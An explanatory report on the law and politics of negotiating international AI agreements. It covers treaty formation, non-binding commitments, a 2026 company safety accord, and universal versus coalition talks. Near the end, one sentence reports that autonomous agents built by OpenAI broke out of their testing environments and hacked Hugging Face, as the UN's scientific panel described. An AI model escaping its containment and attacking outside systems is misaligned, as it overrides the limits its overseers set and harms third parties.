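# Negotiating international AI agreements: official processes and the role of draft treaty texts

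## What an international agreement is and who can make one

Governments make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) in several forms, from declarations that ministers endorse at summits to legally binding treaties. Only states, and organisations that states have empowered to do so, can conclude a treaty, but people outside government have written complete draft treaties on advanced AI. Old and fairly clear rules, which are not specific to AI, determine how such a draft could become law and whether that requires official negotiations among many states.

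The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026 the convention had twenty-one signatories and was still not in force.

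### What makes a text a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as an international agreement that states conclude in writing and that international law governs, whatever its name. A convention, a protocol, an exchange of letters and even a memorandum of understanding can qualify. Wikipedia's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* listed 118 parties in February 2026. Many states, including the United States, are not parties, but the convention's core rules also apply to them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

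Article 2 mentions only states. Organisations such as the EU can also conclude treaties if their members have given them that capacity, and a second Vienna Convention from 1986 contains rules for those treaties.

The hard part of the definition is the phrase about international law, because it depends on what the governments intended. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, had to decide whether a document with "Convention" in its title was a treaty. Gabon said that its president and the president of Equatorial Guinea had signed the text in the city of Bata in 1974. Its ten articles ceded territory, recognised sovereignty over islands and drew a maritime boundary. Gabon had registered it with the United Nations (UN) in 2004, and the UN had published it in its official treaty series. The judges found, by fourteen votes to one, that it was not a treaty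 with the force of law.

In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the judges started from the principle that a treaty requires an intention to be legally bound. They looked for that intention in the wording, the circumstances of the signing and the two governments' later conduct. The wording was inconclusive, since some clauses seemed to make the boundary depend on later agreements, and hardly any record of the meeting survived. The governments' conduct settled the matter. Neither ever put the text into effect, and neither invoked it when they negotiated between 1979 and 2003 over the questions it had supposedly resolved.

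Registration did not help Gabon. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, states that UN officials do not make a document a treaty by registering it.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has also been working on the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on agreements that are not legally binding. Under these drafts, whether an agreement binds depends on the participants' intention, assessed case by case. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to establish that intention. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that the experts did not call such a clause conclusive because other provisions might contradict it, for example one that sets up a procedure for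 settling disputes. The Commission has not yet settled its list of indicators for texts that have no such clause.

According to Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, some members also warned against applying the Bata judgment too broadly. They argued that the central question in that case was whether the document was a treaty or only a draft treaty. The case is therefore a less certain guide to summit declarations than to drafts.

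### Commitments that are not treaties

A political commitment is a declaration or pledge that governments do not intend to be legally binding. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation or lose the cooperation of others, but it has not broken international law. Most of what governments have agreed on AI is of this kind. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes these commitments as "soft law" and argues that states still make the decisive choices about them, however many companies and civil society groups take part. Such texts can have some indirect legal relevance. Members of the Commission pointed out that a non-binding agreement may, for instance, serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined.

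The legal force of a UN resolution depends on which body adopts it. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, can mostly only make recommendations. Its 2024 Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact annexed to it, is a political commitment in the form of a resolution. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can adopt decisions that all UN members must carry out. That obligation comes from the UN Charter, a treaty those states had already joined.

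A technical standard is a specification, for example of how to test or document a product. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish these standards. ISO's members are national standards institutes, some of them private. Compliance is voluntary unless a statute, contract or treaty requires it.

Companies cannot be parties to a treaty because they lack the legal capacity to conclude one. A company's pledge to test its models before release may have consequences under national law, but it creates no obligation between states. A company also does not gain treaty-making capacity by signing an agreement with an international body, so Microsoft did not gain it by concluding a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe in October 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

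Treaties apply to companies through governments, and the AI convention gives each party some choice about how. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's main obligations directly to private actors, while Ukraine said it would use "other appropriate measures". The EU said it would use its AI Act. In each case, the government or the EU makes the commitment to the other parties, and companies must follow domestic or EU law.

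### Who may act for a state

Article 7 of the Vienna Convention sets out who can act for a state in making a treaty. The head of state, the head of government and the foreign minister can take every step by virtue of their office. Ambassadors may adopt a text agreed with the country where they serve, and delegates whom a state has accredited to a conference or an international organisation may adopt a text there. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state designates that person to act for it.

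Where the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of a treaty (its official custodian), one of the three office-holders must sign the instrument of full powers. The instrument must identify the treaty and name an individual, not just a post such as "the permanent representative". Full powers differ from credentials, which admit a delegate to a conference and allow that delegate to sign its Final Act, but not the treaty itself.

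Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority to represent the state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. These articles do not require the representative to be a career official, so a government could give full powers to a law professor. The professor would then be acting for the state, with authority that came entirely from the document.

### From adopted text to binding law

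When negotiators finish, they adopt the text. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a proposed treaty. By default, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text. At an international conference, the default is a two-thirds vote, although many forums work by consensus instead. The states then authenticate the text, which fixes the definitive wording.

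Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state to its substance. A delegation can vote for a treaty that its government never joins. The only provisions that apply from adoption are those needed to get the treaty started, such as the rules on how states join and when it takes effect.

Signature comes next, and people often overestimate its legal effect. In some treaties, mostly bilateral ones, signature alone expresses consent to be bound. Most multilateral treaties provide for signature subject to ratification. A state that signs on those terms takes on no positive obligations under the treaty, only the limited duty in Article 18 to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

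The scope of that duty is debatable. A state would very likely breach Article 18 if it signed a treaty requiring it to hand over equipment to an inspectorate, then destroyed the equipment before ratifying. A state that continues an activity the treaty will restrict is probably within its rights, since otherwise signature would have the same effect as ratification.

Ratification is the act by which a signatory tells the other states that it consents to be bound. The word can also mean the domestic approval that a constitution may require from parliament, and the United Nations handbook warns against confusing the two. A parliamentary vote alone does not bind the state internationally. The government must also deposit an instrument of ratification or complete whatever equivalent step the treaty prescribes. For the AI convention, the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101,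 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU then ratified on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). There is usually no deadline for ratifying, so a signatory can wait for years. A state that did not sign can often join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect.

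Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the obligations do not apply until the treaty enters into force, and each treaty sets its own threshold for that. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications or equivalent acts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state on a list of forty-four, and some of them have not ratified it, so it has never entered into force. The AI convention has a lower threshold. Wikipedia's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* puts it at five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of about three months. In October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and seventeen other states had signed but not ratified, so they had only the signatory's duty.

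Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). The treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent. This matters for AI because a country that hosts leading developers could stay out of an agreement that nearly every other country has joined.

### Official, multilateral and universal

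Arguments about where to negotiate on AI tend to conflate three properties of a process. A process is official if authorised representatives of states conduct it under agreed rules, multilateral if three or more states take part, and universal if it is open to all states. None of these properties determines whether the outcome is legally binding.

"Multilateral" also has a stricter meaning. The classic academic definition, which Natorski takes from the political scientist John Ruggie, also requires states to coordinate according to general principles of conduct. Some scholars go further and say that multilateralism, unlike coalitions of the willing, is inclusive and does not discriminate. In treaty practice, only the number of parties matters. Someone who insists that AI agreements need a "multilateral" process may therefore mean either that two powers are too few or that every state should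 have a seat.

| Case | Official | Multilateral | Universal | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms treaty between two powers | Yes | No | No | Yes, on the two parties |
| Summit declaration | Yes | Usually | Rarely | No |
| Treaty among twenty states | Yes | Yes | Only if all states could take part | Yes, on its parties once in force |
| Talks between retired officials and scholars | No | No, as no state takes part | No | No |

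Two states can make a binding international agreement without any others. In 1987, after official negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which committed them to eliminate a whole class of missiles. No third state was a party.

A summit declaration can have wide official support without being legally binding. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government, twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI systems. The declaration was official because governments negotiated its wording. But the host had chosen whom to invite, and no participant took on a legal obligation.

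A treaty can be open to every state even if only some states negotiated it, so the word "universal" can be ambiguous. For example, twenty governments might agree on a text and then let any other state accede. States that joined later would have the same rights and duties as the original parties, but no say over the wording unless the parties agreed to amend it.

The last row describes Track 2 diplomacy, a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced in 1981 for unofficial contacts between people from states in dispute. The best-known case is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to meet in 1957. When serving officials join such talks in a private capacity, the talks are usually called Track 1.5. Participants can try out ideas their governments are not ready to endorse, and may take those ideas home to people with power, but they cannot commit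 anyone. If former ministers from thirty countries signed the same text on AI, it would legally be a document by thirty private individuals.

### The legal position of an outside draft

The Vienna Convention contains no rule about who may write the first version of a treaty. A university, a campaign group or a company can draft one, with definitions, inspection procedures and clauses on entry into force. Endorsements may give the draft political weight, but in law it remains a private document until states adopt a text based on it and then consent to be bound. States may change any part of it during that process. The Bata case suggests that judges apply the consent requirement strictly, since they did not find it met even by a text that two presidents were said to have signed.

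The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a similar history. The International Law Commission completed a draft of seventy-five articles in 1966. The United Nations General Assembly then convened a conference of authorised state representatives, which met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 and adopted the convention on the basis of that draft. It entered into force in January 1980, after thirty-five states had joined. The drafters were experts whom states had elected and asked for a text, a much stronger position than any outside group has, but their articles had no force as a treaty for more than thirteen years.

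## The case for official negotiation, premise by premise

Only states can turn a draft into binding law. It may seem to follow that AI agreements must come out of official talks among many states, but that conclusion needs more than a rule about legal capacity. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Only states can bind states.
2. Only states can compel companies on their territory, admit foreign inspectors and control exports of chips.
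3. States comply more readily with rules they helped to write.
4. Negotiation reveals limits and possible trades that no outside author can know.
5. AI risks and AI supply chains cross borders, so an agreement has to include many states.

If all five are true, states should negotiate AI agreements through official multilateral processes.

The first premise is a legal rule, and the second mostly describes what governments can do and companies cannot. Together they make a strong case for official talks, but two governments meeting alone would satisfy both. The case for including many states depends on premises 3 and 5. If risks and supply chains cross borders (premise 5), the rules need to apply in many countries, and if states comply better with rules they helped to write (premise 3), those countries should take part in the drafting. A handful of governments could make rules just for themselves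 without premise 5, or write the rules and invite everyone else to accede without premise 3.

### Authority and the power to compel

The law of treaties settles premise 1. Natorski concludes from several cases that governments also have the decisive say over non-binding AI texts. Japan, Italy and Canada put AI on the agenda of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, when they held the presidency. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had an expert group prepare a preliminary draft of its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and member states then negotiated the text among themselves. Companies and civil society groups took part in the preparatory work on the Council of Europe's AI convention, but governments excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want to disclose states' positions.

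Natorski finds the same division in how governments' agreements are carried out. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies adopted their own business pledge, while leaders and ministers issued separate declarations. The pattern is consistent, but Natorski studied forums that governments had set up or already belonged to, where governments would be expected to be in charge.

Premise 2 is slightly too strong, because a company can admit auditors by contract and a chipmaker can turn away a customer. But only a government can force an unwilling company to comply, or give another state's officials a legal right to enter a data centre.

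The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme that would depend on this power. A developer would notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. The firm supplying the computing power would check the notification before granting access to a large cluster. The brief compares this to banks verifying customers' identities and airlines verifying passenger lists. Private firms do the checking in those industries because the law requires them to.

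A government could set up such a scheme at home without consulting anyone, so premise 2 by itself supports only government action. It also supports negotiation when one government needs others to use their powers in the same way.

### Whether authorship improves compliance

Premise 3 is probably the weakest of the five. Some public health scholars support it with the example of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), a treaty that states negotiated through the World Health Organization (WHO). *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that negotiating and ratifying a treaty gives its norms credibility and legitimacy, which help governments put them into practice. Uruguay, for instance, relied heavily on the convention when it defended a tobacco measure before a tribunal.

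That is a real benefit, but it came from the treaty's legal status. A country that acceded later, without helping to write the treaty, could have used it in the same way.

Governments care about taking part. During the talks on the Global Digital Compact, China and the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, insisted that states should lead the process and that all of them should participate fully and equally. This is decent evidence that governments resent exclusion and may decline to join an agreement that others wrote, but much weaker evidence about how they behave once they have joined.

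A state that helps write a treaty may still not join it. The United States helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention and got the closed sessions it asked for, but as of October 2026 it had signed the convention without ratifying it.

The voluntary WHO code of practice on recruiting health workers from abroad, which WHO's member states adopted themselves, supports the same conclusion. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, researchers questioned informed people in four high-income countries eleven months after adoption and again after four years. Both times, most respondents reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. A binding text might have had more effect, but the member states' authorship was not enough by itself to bring about significant change.

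Even where the states that wrote a treaty do comply with it, there are at least two explanations besides ownership of the rules. One is selection, since a country that has already banned tobacco advertising gives up nothing by joining a treaty that requires a ban. A researcher comparing members with non-members will then find less advertising among the members, although the treaty may not have reduced it. The other is that negotiating states can remove any obligation they do not intend to meet, then comply because the final text requires little of them.

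The tobacco treaty shows how much these distinctions can matter. Many of the policies it recommends, such as higher taxes, work well in countries that adopt them. But *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* found no sign that adopting the treaty itself had sped up the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption.

A cleaner test of ownership would compare states that negotiated a treaty with states that acceded to it later. Both groups have the same obligations, but only the first helped write them. The test would still be imperfect, because states that joined later may differ in wealth or in how much they care about the subject. Without such evidence, it seems reasonable to accept a modest version of premise 3, that states are more likely to join a treaty if they had a chance to amend the text. The stronger claim, that states comply better with a treaty because they helped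 write it, is plausible but has little direct support.

### What treaties have achieved

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, the scholar of global health law who led the ten-year project, described the search in an article for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. The paper includes a statistical synthesis of the 82 higher-quality studies.

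In the study, treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the effects states intended, but treaties in other fields, including the environment and human rights, mostly did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the study, cited the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as likely to have increased child labour. That result calls for caution, since a country that counted working children more carefully after joining would show the same rise.

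Treaties with enforcement mechanisms were the other exception. Hoffman and colleagues found that, of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by team members Poirier and Hoffman, advises policymakers to use enforcement mechanisms more.

Trade treaties have probably succeeded in part because they are reciprocal. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose members lower trade barriers in return for lower barriers elsewhere and can bring claims against members they believe have cheated. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. A government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing from the other parties, so they have less reason to act. Disarmament treaties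 rely on independent inspection because every state has an interest in whether each of the others complies.

A limit on training dangerous AI systems would probably resemble disarmament most closely, because each rival would want proof that the others had stopped. But negotiators could add a trade-like element. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions the possibility of reserving large-scale computing power for certified developers from participating countries. A state would then lack access to this valuable resource for as long as it stayed outside the agreement.

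The review is mostly evidence against premise 3. States negotiated virtually all of these treaties themselves, so if authorship reliably produced compliance, the record should look better. The result is more striking because states tend to join treaties they would obey anyway, which should make treaties look more effective than they are. However, the treaties that had an impact seemed to achieve it through social pressure and changing norms rather than slower legal processes, which fits the ownership idea. Such norms might form during negotiation, among other places, although the review did not isolate negotiation's contribution.

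The review's 224 studies can cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties that states have concluded, presumably those with readily available statistics. Enforcement may also be as much a result of governments' support for a treaty as a cause of its success, since governments accept penalties most easily where they already want the rules, as in trade. Adding penalties to a treaty that its parties dislike might just lead them to leave. Statistical studies are also badly suited to treaties that aim to prevent rare disasters, because the data would not show that an agreement had stopped a nuclear war, for example.

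The team's earlier research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, also listed a comparison between treaties that bind a few countries and treaties with almost 200 parties. Enforcement was the only design choice that stood out in the published findings, so the review does not support the idea that having more member states makes a treaty work better.

### What negotiators learn from each other

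Governments have good reasons to hide the limits of what they would accept. According to a government representative whom Natorski interviewed, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote its 2019 recommendation on AI, the chair steered the discussions towards a framework that the United States could accept. Any outside author could have guessed that American approval would matter, but finding out which wording would secure it took conversations with American officials.

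The same difficulty is more serious with inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as where a country's chips are or how much computing power it has, could reveal strategically sensitive information. Scholars can design an inspection system that minimises such leaks, but only the governments concerned can decide which leaks they would tolerate and what they would want in exchange.

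"No outside author can know" is still an exaggeration. Some limits become public, as when the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse the February 2025 Paris summit's statement, which referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Negotiators also bluff, so some of the limits they state in official talks are not real. Premise 4 does support a weaker claim, that an outside draft is very unlikely to be acceptable as written. This holds for talks of any size, and governments may well be franker with one counterpart than in talks among 190 countries.

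### How many states the problem involves

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to purely domestic rules. First, the hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably require international cooperation. Second, harm from AI can reach countries other than the one where the developer is based. Third, a government that regulates alone may fear falling behind a rival that does not regulate, which puts pressure on both to neglect safety.

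All three are good reasons for more than one state to act, but they do not show that all states must. The evidence from computing power is mixed on that question. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, and few companies have the resources to develop frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board takes this to mean that a verification system would need the support of fewer players. The Board also notes that developers can rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around controls that track where chips are.

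Biosecurity specialists face a similar problem with companies that make synthetic DNA to order. They worry that someone will order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen from a supplier that does not screen its customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* contends that an unregulated supplier in any country can undermine safeguards in the others by becoming a safe haven for such buyers. It therefore favours obligations on every state, while conceding that consensus on new ones would be hard to reach in the current political climate.

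How well the comparison applies depends on what an AI agreement is meant to control. Very large training runs need thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so a small country cannot quickly become a safe haven for them, and exporters could stop supplying one that tried. Misuse is harder to contain because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can copy and run it almost anywhere. An agreement to limit frontier training could therefore start with the few states that host developers, chipmakers and large data centres, while an agreement against misuse would need many more states.

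Premise 5 shows that rules must eventually cover many states. Whether all of those states need to join the talks from the start depends on the evidence about authorship, which is weaker, so the choice between universal, coalition and two-power talks remains open.

### Agreements among AI companies

The most serious alternative to official negotiation is a direct agreement among the companies that build frontier AI. Because these companies are few and control the systems, an agreement among half a dozen of them might cover more of the relevant activity than a treaty among sixty states. They also would not have to wait for parliaments to approve it.

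The best current example is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models act as intended), and to have independent audits and review by an independent board committee. Nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

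In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the joint commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

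The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them:

| Step for each company | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
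| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Put minimum in-house standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent board members examine compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

This is fast. The first deadlines fell about three months after the signing, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. If the companies keep to the schedule, auditors will gain experience examining frontier models, which could later help governments write workable treaty provisions. Companies can also revise their controls within weeks when a new risk appears, while amending a treaty usually requires another round of ratification.

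But the promises are weak in places. As Stan points out, they remain voluntary, and a company could hire an auditor by the deadline without ever setting a date for the audit to finish. The standards due in January are internal. For the board reviews, the companies commit only to "aim" for a meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

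Voluntary pledges meant to be temporary can also last longer than intended. In July 2023, companies made an earlier set of commitments at the White House, including one to have outsiders test their models for dangerous weaknesses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended these commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Duball described the new Accord as another stopgap. Congress was at an impasse, and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

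Outsiders may not see the terms. On 9 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish a different voluntary framework, under which the government reviews frontier systems, and objected to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). States can keep secrets too, but the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties so that the UN can publish them.

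A more fundamental problem arises if companies try to agree on the speed of development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that rivals harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition, because subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

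The suit is only an allegation, and public statements of support may not legally amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

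The Accord largely avoids this antitrust risk because a promise to hire an auditor does not limit what a company sells or how quickly it develops its next model. For the same reason, it cannot replace the agreements that many treaty advocates want. A joint limit on training is the kind of restraint most exposed to an antitrust claim when competitors arrange it privately. If a government imposed the same limit by law, perhaps to carry out a treaty, companies would have a much better defence because they would be obeying a public rule.

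Company agreements also leave gaps that better drafting would not close. All six signatories of the Accord are American, so no Chinese developer takes part. A signatory can leave with only some embarrassment, and new companies have no obligations under it. The companies cannot control exports or give foreign inspectors legal powers. They also cannot make promises on behalf of the US government, whose military use of AI may be what a rival government worries about. Natorski leaves open whether companies could build a lasting framework at the margins of state authority while competing for the same market. The most developed attempt so far has needed a president to convene it and a government task force to get dates from the signatories.

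A treaty is not better by default, since one that only asked governments to encourage audits would have most of the Accord's weaknesses and would arrive years later. Hoffman and colleagues' findings suggest that official negotiation is worthwhile mainly when states use it to agree on something companies cannot provide, above all inspections and penalties that apply to participants who would prefer to avoid them.

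## Which states should negotiate first: all of them, a coalition or two powers

Governments that want an AI agreement with inspections and penalties have three plausible ways to begin. They can open talks to every state, most likely at the UN. A group of willing states can write the rules and let others join later. Or the United States and China, home to most frontier AI development, can settle the main terms between themselves. In *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, New York University's Center on International Cooperation (2026) found that AI diplomacy was moving on all three tracks in September 2026. It suggested that the coalition and US-China tracks might eventually meet in the UN's processes.

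The three options differ more in where negotiations start than in where they end. A treaty among nearly all states can begin as a text written by two governments, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in the 1960s. The choice mainly determines who shapes the text early, when it is still easy to change.

### Participation against depth

The more governments a treaty has to satisfy, the less it can usually require of each. When a state holds out, the others can compensate it, exempt it or soften the rule for everyone, and the last is often easiest.

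In a hypothetical world, Power A has 50 per cent of frontier computing power, Power B has 20 per cent, a coalition of twenty willing states has 20 per cent and everyone else has 10 per cent. A rule's strictness is the fraction of dangerous training runs it stops where it applies, so a rule with strictness 0.5 stops half of them. An agreement's coverage is the fraction of dangerous training it prevents worldwide. If dangerous runs occur in proportion to computing power, coverage equals the members' share of computing power multiplied by the strictness of their rule.

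| Who agrees | Share of frontier computing | Strictness of the rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, in one negotiation | 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| The twenty willing states | 20% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Power A and Power B | 70% | 0.5 | 35% |
| Power A and the twenty states | 70% | 0.6 | 42% |
| The two powers first, then everyone, on a slightly softer text | 100% | 0.45 | 45% |

The twenty willing states write by far the strictest rule but prevent the least. This ranking depends on the strictness figures, however, which nobody knows before the talks. If the two powers would accept a strictness of only 0.25, their coverage would fall to 17.5 per cent, below that of the universal treaty.

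The table also applies the same rule to everyone in an agreement. The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the trade-off largely disappears when a treaty can set different obligations for different members. If the two powers kept to 0.5, the twenty states to 0.9 and everyone else to 0.2, coverage would be 55 per cent, more than in any row of the table.

The real distribution of computing power is more lopsided than the invented one. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. On those figures, a coalition without either country could cover at most about 10 per cent of that computing power, however strict its rule. The two powers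 could cover up to 90 per cent, and a coalition of every state except China up to 85 per cent.

This arithmetic works for a limit on frontier training but not for a rule against misuse of published models. It also overstates coverage if a strict rule in one country pushes a developer to train its next model in another.

### Starting with every state

Most governments have had no part in making the existing AI agreements. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none.

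A universal negotiation would fix that directly, and many governments now seem to want a say. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) quotes the Assembly's president as saying that more delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. At the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight.

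Including all states from the start has a practical argument behind it as well as one about fairness. If states are more likely to join a treaty they had a chance to amend, talks among all of them should produce more members. That would matter most for an agreement against misuse, which nearly every state would need to join.

The main objection to starting with all 193 UN members is that they will either agree on very little or split. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member, split in November 2026 when it approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) relays the details from the UN's press release. Russia introduced the draft, which would endorse the UN as a place for states to discuss civilian AI and development.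 Other passages dealt with support for the UN's scientific panel and for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all members.

The opponents gave quite different reasons:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions there had begun.
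- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom took the vote itself as proof that the text lacked consensus.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything. According to Aleshin (2026), in the Russian news report *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, described the supporters as states that want a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations.

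Some of the states in between had more practical concerns. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the Dialogue's second session. This is a weakness of the universal route, because a small delegation can have a formal seat and still lack the staff to follow the talks.

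The draft got 79 of the 136 votes cast for or against, which was enough under the committee's simple majority rule. A treaty conference that followed the Vienna Convention's default would need two-thirds, or 91 votes.

The 57 votes do not show general opposition to a UN role. Norway voted against this draft two months after its prime minister asked UN members to consider a new international institution for AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the 40-member scientific panel over the objections of only two states, the United States and Paraguay (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). Since the Assembly had the same members both times, the text's content, its timing and probably its sponsor seem to explain much of the difference.

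Supporters of the universal route can also point out that majority voting gives no single state a veto. That makes a text easier to adopt but does less to bring in the states it most needs to cover. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty adopted over American objections could similarly have many members that together hold very little of the world's computing power.

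### What Washington and Beijing say about the UN

In his UN General Assembly speech in September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also reports that he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while watching it closely.

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. In July, according to the UN's scientific panel, autonomous agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France argued that AI is a matter of international peace and security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier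 to obtain in cyber operations, biology and chemistry.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, the two AI superpowers took opposite positions in responding to France.

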